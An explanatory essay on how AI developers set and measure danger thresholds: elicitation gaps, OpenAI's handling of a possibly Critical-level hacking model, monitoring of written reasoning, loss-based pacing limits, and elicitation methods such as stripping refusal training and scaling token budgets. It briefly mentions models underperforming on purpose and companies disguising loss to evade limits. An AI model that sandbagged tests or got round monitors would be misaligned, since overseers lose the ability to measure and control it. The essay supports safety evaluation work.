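To calculate it, suppose the measure is a task horizon, meaning the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Let *D* be the danger level, *e* the elicitation gap expressed as a ratio, and *g* the factor by which ability grows between tests. If testers measure a horizon of *m* hours, the model's real horizon today may be as high as *e* × *m*. By the next test it may be *g* × *e* × *m*. To keep that below *D*, the developer has to act when the measured horizon reaches

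*m* = *D* / (*g* × *e*)

If the danger level is 40 hours, ability doubles between tests, and the elicitation gap is a factor of 2, then action must begin when a model measures 40 / (2 × 2) = 10 hours. A model that measures just under 10 hours could really be just under 20, and could reach just under 40 by the next test.

This assumes the developer can put safeguards in place immediately. Suppose tests are four months apart, ability doubles every four months and safeguards take another four months to build. The model's ability may double twice before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger falls to 5 hours. Preparing the safeguards in advance would raise the trigger back to 10 hours. The developer could also pause training while it builds them, as long as it doesn't improve the model in other ways, such as giving it better tools.

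The elicitation gap is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows what the best possible method would have achieved. If the real gap is a factor of 4, a model measured at 10 hours has already reached the danger level. OpenAI proposes using a cautious upper estimate if a model might be underperforming on purpose. The formula is also based on fairly steady growth in ability, so a sudden jump could use up the whole buffer between two tests.

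Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one confidently. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's abilities. The change was honest about the state of the science, but it made it harder for an outsider to show that Anthropic had waited too long. A rough number with stated assumptions would be better, because others could dispute the assumptions.

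### When a company cannot rule out the danger

A developer may also have a model that might already be past the threshold and no test good enough to tell whether it is. OpenAI faced this with the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

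Under an ordinary threshold, the strictest safeguards begin when someone shows that the model has crossed it. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, they begin unless someone shows that the model hasn't crossed it. If OpenAI's experts had thought there was a 20% chance that Astra was at the Critical level, only the second rule would have required the strictest safeguards.

Acting on a 20% chance that a model is Critical can be reasonable. Suppose a month of extra precautions costs $100 million and would prevent the $10 billion of expected damage that a Critical model would cause without them. The precautions are worth their cost if the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 1% ($100 million divided by $10 billion). A developer needs stronger evidence to safely skip precautions when the possible harm is greater or the precautions are cheaper.

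OpenAI tightened its controls while Astra was still undeployed. It introduced stricter isolation and encryption, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began using automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning whenever Astra acted as an agent, including during training and testing, so that security staff could interrupt anything dangerous.

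OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single incident. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, though it attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra's abilities.

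On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra had reached the Critical level, which it had previously been unable to rule out. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

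This is strong evidence that Astra is very good at hacking, but it doesn't show that Astra meets every part of the threshold. To reach the Critical level, a model must attack "many" such systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI's two detailed examples involve one browser and one operating system, and the company doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts helped. It also used private tests and judged the evidence as a whole. From the announcement alone, an outsider could be more confident that OpenAI was right not to rule out the Critical level than that Astra had reached it.

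The episode also exposed a problem with the response that the threshold was supposed to trigger. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the company for not working out its response to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements and designated Astra as Critical four days later.

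Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how one reads it. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in early August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. By September OpenAI had introduced many safeguards and judged them sufficient. It described the safeguards' aims and some test results, but it didn't give a general standard that an outsider could use to check whether development should have resumed. A company that writes such a standard after building the model will be under pressure to choose one the model can meet.

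An obvious objection to the "cannot rule out" rule is that every strong model counts as dangerous by default. Nobody can prove that a model has no way of doing something, and even good evidence becomes harder to offer as models begin to pass all the available tests. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If every new model triggers the rule, staff may start to treat it as a formality.

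The rule applies to a specific capability and requires reasonable confidence, not proof, that a model is below the threshold. A strong model can stay below it, as OpenAI had assessed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. Only the developer can build harder tests for an undeployed model. It has a reason to build them if the uncertainty costs it money, but a rule that applies only once danger is proven rewards it for testing less thoroughly.

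This reply is most convincing when the response to uncertainty is limited. Anthropic responded to its doubts by committing to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which it could do without stopping work. Isolation and monitoring require more of a developer, but a modest probability of serious harm still easily justifies them. An indefinite halt is much harder to justify on the same evidence, especially if the developer has no way to end it. Before testing, a developer that adopts the rule should therefore decide which results would clear a model. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August didn't specify any such results for Astra.

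## Inferring capability from training compute and prediction error

Training compute and prediction error are both available before anyone has tested a model on any task. Using them to infer a dangerous skill means inferring prediction error from compute, then general ability from prediction error, then skill at a particular task from general ability. Each step is less reliable than the one before it.

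### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure its error, an engineer takes text the model has not seen and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

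Here *n* is the number of tokens. The perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.15. The perplexity is about 3.2, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

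People often say "perplexity" when they mean its logarithm. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives GPT-3.5 a perplexity score of about 0.99. This must be the logarithm, because perplexity is never below 1.

### From compute to loss

Loss falls as compute increases, and within one way of training models it falls very regularly. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

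*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*

A language model's loss, or prediction error, roughly follows *L* = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *C* is the training compute. Engineers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small training runs. The constant *c* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the floor is 0.5, *b* is 0.05 and a small run ends with a loss of 1.5. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, so ten times the compute gives a loss of 1.39 and a thousand times gives 1.21.

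The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve of this kind, which OpenAI fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, without using any results from that run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

This worked because OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as the large one. Better data or a better training method changes the constants, so an outsider who knows only a model's compute can't say much about its loss. The Chinese news report *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff in October that the company's newly pretrained model outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute. Suleyman was relying on confidential information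 about OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't check the ratio. Ranking models by compute, which some laws use as the basis for a presumption of danger, can give the wrong order even within a single company. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5.

### From loss to a particular skill

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would not be enough to establish whether a model can do a task, because the loss is an average over every token, while success may depend on a handful of them. Imagine a browser attack that takes 1,000 tokens to write, of which ten are critical. If a model gives each critical token a probability of 0.1, its chance of getting all ten right is one in ten billion. If each probability rises to 0.9, the chance is about 35%. This would turn a useless model into a dangerous one, but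 reduce its loss on the attack by only 0.022. The loss would fall by about as much if the model became 2% better at predicting the 990 routine tokens, which would not make it any better at hacking. Attacks also make up a tiny part of any ordinary evaluation text, so the overall loss would fall by far less.

OpenAI did manage to predict one skill before it trained GPT-4. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and models that had used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. OpenAI assumed that

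average of −ln(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

where α and *k* are positive constants. If a small model passes 5% of the time, the left-hand side is about 3. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that by 0.8. After three such increases it is about 1.5, a pass rate of roughly 22%. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

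The method cannot forecast a skill that no earlier model has shown, which is a serious limitation for danger thresholds. OpenAI could fit the curve only on problems that every smaller model had solved at least once, because nobody can estimate a trend from scores that are all zero. It could therefore forecast only how much better GPT-4 would be at things weaker models could sometimes do. The report also described a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

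Later research gives some support to the idea that loss is a better guide to capability than compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, they did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. But all the models had the same training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and basic design, which models from rival companies do not share.

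In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto dealt with those differences by analyzing the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, without training any of their own. A few underlying factors explained nearly all the variation in the scores, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those factors. The researchers could predict GPT-4's performance on harder, agentic tasks from simple tests. The method could help with an undeployed model whose relatives are public, but it requires either some test scores for the new model or an assumption that it resembles its relatives. That assumption may be wrong, since a company may have withheld the model because it differs from them.

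*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to predict that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while agents with only basic supporting software would solve 54%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a respectable forecast, but the gap between 54% and 87% came largely from how much effort people put into elicitation, which neither compute nor loss measures. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that only 39% of cases showed a simple trend in task performance as loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

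### Pachocki's proposal

Despite these problems, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November 2026 that the industry should use loss to pace AI development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he published the company's figures, which AI companies usually keep secret. The evaluation data is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The table gives the values Pachocki reported, with perplexities calculated assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

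| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model he does not name | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | New capabilities he cannot predict |

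In Pachocki's view, pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then elicit the ones people want. Loss tracks the creation of these latent capabilities. It also stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks, since those that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly useless by the time of GPT-4.

Pachocki is most worried that AI will speed up pretraining research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which began solving them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not enough for it to keep up. OpenAI's loss was already falling much faster in 2026, which he attributes mostly to earlier research and spending on compute,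 and only in small part to automation.

Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer could push a model's loss below a limit until the industry had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and how to attack one another's arguments that such models are safe. He wants this done before anyone, presumably including the developer's own staff, first uses the models.

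He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, and he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities in his table would appear at these values. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point more bluntly. Thezvi doubts that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because at a company like OpenAI everything tends to improve at once. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation from a short series of models at one company, and nobody has a theory of why a given skill should appear at a given loss.

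A limit on loss suits undeployed models because it can apply during training, and engineers can use a scaling law to estimate when a run will reach it. Refusals don't affect the measurement, because nobody is asking the model to do anything. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph includes an internal successor to GPT-6.2 Astra with a lower loss, so the public now has one measurement of a model it can't use. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute, since much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

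### Comparing figures from different companies

A limit that applies to several companies needs a measurement that can be compared between them. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict the same file. The first splits it into 2,500 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total error of 2,000. The second splits it into 2,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.95, for a total error of 1,900. The second model predicted the file better, despite its higher log-perplexity.

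The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (*L* × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The first model gets 0.289 bits per byte and the second gets 0.274, which ranks them correctly. Changes of tokenizer may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own series. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens from the same code, each token is harder to predict, and later models would look less improved on the graph than they are.

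A model's bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. A model trained heavily on code will do well on a code sample, even if it is no better at biology. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this distorts OpenAI's graph, since recent models have had more training on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* has some evidence against that. Ivanov measured the losses of publicly downloadable models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and his main finding barely changed whichever he used. However, results on single datasets sometimes matched less well, and OpenAI's published figures come from a single dataset that the company admits is small.

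Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible in at least one case. With OpenAI's permission, it ran MAI-2 Base, apparently the model Suleyman had described to staff in October, on OpenAI's own evaluation data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the result is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Suleyman described it as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker claim than the one he had made to his staff. He also called Microsoft's access to the data a special case and suggested that a wider comparison would need bits per byte and different datasets.

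OpenAI can't hand its code to every rival, and a company that has the test data could train on it to lower its loss. Under a limit, though, a company that wants to keep training is more likely to cheat by making its loss look high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to leave the kind of text that the evaluation uses out of training. An inspector would therefore need to choose the text, keep it secret and run the model herself. The limit would then lose much of its appeal, because companies could no longer just publish a number.

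### Progress that loss does not record

Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. The most important is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This makes models much more capable without reducing the loss he measures.

OpenAI's graph shows how large the omission is. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5. As thezvi reads the graph, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Broader measures of ability rose quickly during part of the period when loss was flat. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities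 Index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A limit set just below GPT-5.2's loss would not have stopped most of that progress. In July 2025, midway through the period when loss was roughly flat, OpenAI treated a model as High capability for biological weapons for the first time, as a precaution. The model's loss was close to GPT-4's, so it could not have been used to predict this change.

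Pachocki could reply that if later training only elicited what pretraining had already created, the low loss of 2023 was a sign of abilities that OpenAI took three years to bring out. A loss value would then be evidence of what a model can do with a very large elicitation budget. This fits his distinction between creating and eliciting a capability, but it depends on how much reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities rather than teaching new ones, which researchers have not settled. It also makes the figure hard to use, because nobody in 2023 could have told from 0.91 which skills would eventually emerge or how long they would take.

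Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit would slow AI down. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained about 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year in the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

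If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not. No limit existed during the period he studied, and with one in force, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to post-training, which could speed up the remaining progress. They might also run out of abilities to bring out of the same base model, which would slow it. Developers of open-weight models can also train on the answers of stronger closed models, a source of improvement the leaders don't have. Still, this is the best available estimate of the size of the problem, and it suggests that any fixed limit would need a second measure covering post-training, or would have to become stricter over time. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include such a measure, but he doesn't say which measurements he means.

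### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code. This floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, and 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger jump in intelligence. If so, limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow a larger jump at each step.

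The floor is hard to estimate even with good data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) fitted a scaling law to more than 400 models and put the floor for their training text at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed part of the same data and got about 1.82. The difference between these estimates is larger than the gap between GPT-4's loss and 0.80 on OpenAI's scale. The two scales use different text, so this comparison only roughly indicates the uncertainty.

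### Replies from other companies

By early December the proposal had one clear supporter among OpenAI's rivals. Suleyman endorsed it, and Microsoft promised to report its pretraining progress on a common evaluation set. The strongest technical criticism from other companies was that a low score does not prove accuracy, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. They are right, since a model can become very good at predicting the false things people write. The criticism counts against anyone who treats a loss value as proof that a model performs a task correctly, but it counts little against Pachocki, who doesn't use loss to measure truthfulness.

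Anthropic had not published comparable figures when thezvi wrote, and he called on it and Google to do so. He says Anthropic prefers evaluations of capabilities, but complains that it hasn't named a specific alternative metric. He also offers a legal explanation for its silence. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was restricted in what it could say until 14 December. Publishing a new technical figure during that period could expose it to claims that it should have told investors earlier, so its silence is poor evidence of what it thinks of the proposal. For now, thezvi would be content with figures that can't be compared across companies, as long as each company's figures show how its own models have changed.

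### What a loss value can prove

Microsoft's figure shows what an outsider can infer. MAI-2 Base has about the same loss as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model on the same text with the same tokenizer. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, so Microsoft has a strong reason to test MAI-2 Base for hacking at that level and to protect its weights in the meantime. The figure doesn't prove that MAI-2 Base can hack, because Microsoft may have trained it on less security material, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill may have come from OpenAI's post-training.

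A loss value comes closest to proving that a model has a specific skill when the developer has trained a series of models in the same way and the weaker ones already show the skill at a measurable rate. The developer can then make the kind of forecast OpenAI made for coding problems. If five successive models wrote working browser attacks in 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% of attempts as their loss fell, it would be unreasonable to assume that the next model, with an even lower loss, can't write any. Even then, the evidence for the skill comes mostly from tests of the earlier models.

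A high loss doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities, because post-training may have made a model far more capable than its loss suggests. A low loss is more useful as a reason to run new tests. If a developer tested a checkpoint at 0.80 and found no dangerous hacking ability, that result is only weak evidence that a checkpoint at 0.77 lacks it too, and the developer should test again before giving staff the new checkpoint. Developers still have to work out which tasks to use in those tests. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities to expect in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

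## How testers bring out a model's best performance

To find out whether a model has a dangerous skill, testers have to run it on tasks, but the first score usually understates what it can do. The model may refuse, run out of time, lack a tool it needs or misread the format of a question. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model would try to fix these problems. Elicitation means that testers fix them first, so that the score comes closer to what a determined attacker could get.

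### Choosing an attacker to match

Testers first decide whose efforts they want to match, because that determines the resources they need. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before OpenAI published the model's weights. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialized training data and a computing budget of seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

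For an undeployed model, the attacker testers should imagine depends on how someone might get access to it. An employee who can only send the model requests can change the prompts and tools but not the weights. A thief who has the weights can do everything OpenAI's team did, and a foreign intelligence service could outspend that team. If testers imagine a lone amateur and the thief turns out to be a government, their score will understate what the thief can get the model to do, however carefully they carry out the later steps.

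### Removing refusals

Many developers have a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and can test that. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss with a further round of reinforcement learning, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero. With a little tuning, the model did as well as before on general science questions.

Without this step, the biology results would have been badly misleading. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The step did not improve the hacking results, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests.

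Training a model to stop refusing may damage its reasoning, which testers can check by giving it an unrelated exam before and after the training. The model may also answer every question but still perform below its ability, and detecting that takes separate tests.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

Testers can improve a prompt by including a few solved examples or by asking the model to reason step by step. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line. They can add scaffolding, which is software around the model that splits a task into parts, keeps notes and passes work between several copies of the model.

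*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the gains from such techniques. Because benchmarks use different scales, the paper converts every gain into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and an unaided model would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

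The table shows some of their estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the compute used to train the original model, and the running cost is a multiple of what the model costs to run without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
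| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | No increase |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

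Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and the training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Some techniques needed only 0.01%, or $5,000. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, cites similar gains of 5 to 20 times to explain why it researches elicitation.

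These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other people's papers, so they had little confidence in any single estimate. They also didn't know how far the gains from different techniques would add up. Current models already reason step by step and have had a lot of training with tools, so a tester can't expect to multiply a 2026 model's ability by 9 by asking it to do so. The study does establish that cheap changes after training could make a model much more capable, and that people with far less money than an AI company could make them.

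Tools and scaffolding help only if the model uses them well. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser for the hacking tests and trained it to solve challenges with one, but it made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. A browser can also inflate a score if the model finds the answers online, so the team blocked every site they found that contained solutions.

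### More attempts and more computing time

Every test has a limit on how long the model may work, usually a number of tokens. Testers could once set it fairly low, because models got stuck early and extra time was mostly wasted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed for hacking tasks with the models released in November 2025. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

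Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. If a doubling adds 5 points, then going from 10 million to 80 million tokens adds 15, and the next 15 points require 640 million. The cost of approaching a model's best performance therefore rises quickly. At the 50-million-token limit, however, an attempt cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60. A tester who stops at 2 million tokens to save money may miss something that an attacker could find cheaply.

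Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If attempts cost $10 each and 5% succeed, each success costs $200. As the token limit rises, the cost per success usually falls and then rises, because by then the extra tokens only prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The token limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants successes cheaply, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should go beyond it. AISI warns that these results come from hacking and may not hold elsewhere, and that METR's tests suggest they don't hold for all software tasks.

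An attacker can make more attempts instead of letting each one run longer. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each of their professional-level hacking problems to solve 75% of them at least once. That many tries is practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on his own computer, but hundreds of failed break-ins on a live network would probably alert its defenders. The team also had many copies of the model vote on the answers to biology questions, which didn't help.

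### Choosing the best answer from many models

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much benchmarks miss when they test a single model only once. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, covering programming, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. The best single model for each benchmark got 82.4% right on average. If a perfect selector sent every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, the average would rise to 88.8%. If a perfect judge could look at ten answers from each model and pick a correct one whenever there was one, the average would be 95.2%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the selector would remove 54% of the errors and the judge would remove 82%.

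The 82% figure depends on a hypothetical judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing. Running all the models ten times would cost an average of $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so a perfect judge can give a high score to a model that is only guessing. Fowler and his co-authors are all affiliated with Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models.

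*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods for choosing among 33 models. All did much worse than a perfect selector would, and several recent ones, including commercial products, failed to reliably beat a simple baseline.

How much of the 82% an attacker could obtain depends on whether he can recognize a right answer. In hacking he often can, because an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't. He could run ten models overnight and keep any attack that worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has no such quick test, since checking an answer may take months of laboratory work. Testers should therefore give a model many attempts at hacking tasks and count any success, but scoring biology tasks this way would exaggerate the model's ability. They should also test an undeployed model in combination with public ones, because an insider can give each part of a job to whichever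 model does it best.

### The AISI network attack

AISI's best-known hacking test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so AISI expects that it would do better with more tokens.

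Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results suggest a real improvement.

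The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also runs a set of shorter hacking tasks, where it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple scaffolding. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how their ability compares. This is a reasonable way to measure a trend, but AISI says it understates what the models can do, so the scores are unsuitable for comparison with a danger threshold.

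### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal skills that no prompt brings out, but it is the most expensive step, mainly because someone has to collect good examples. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss separately for biology and hacking and got very different results.

In biology, the modified model improved on many of the tests. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had made extra training data for this task. In hacking, the team trained the model on 264 challenges from school, college and other competitions. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, which could have been chance. On simulated networks it scored zero unless it had hints. Three further methods, including training it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts,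 each added at most four percentage points.

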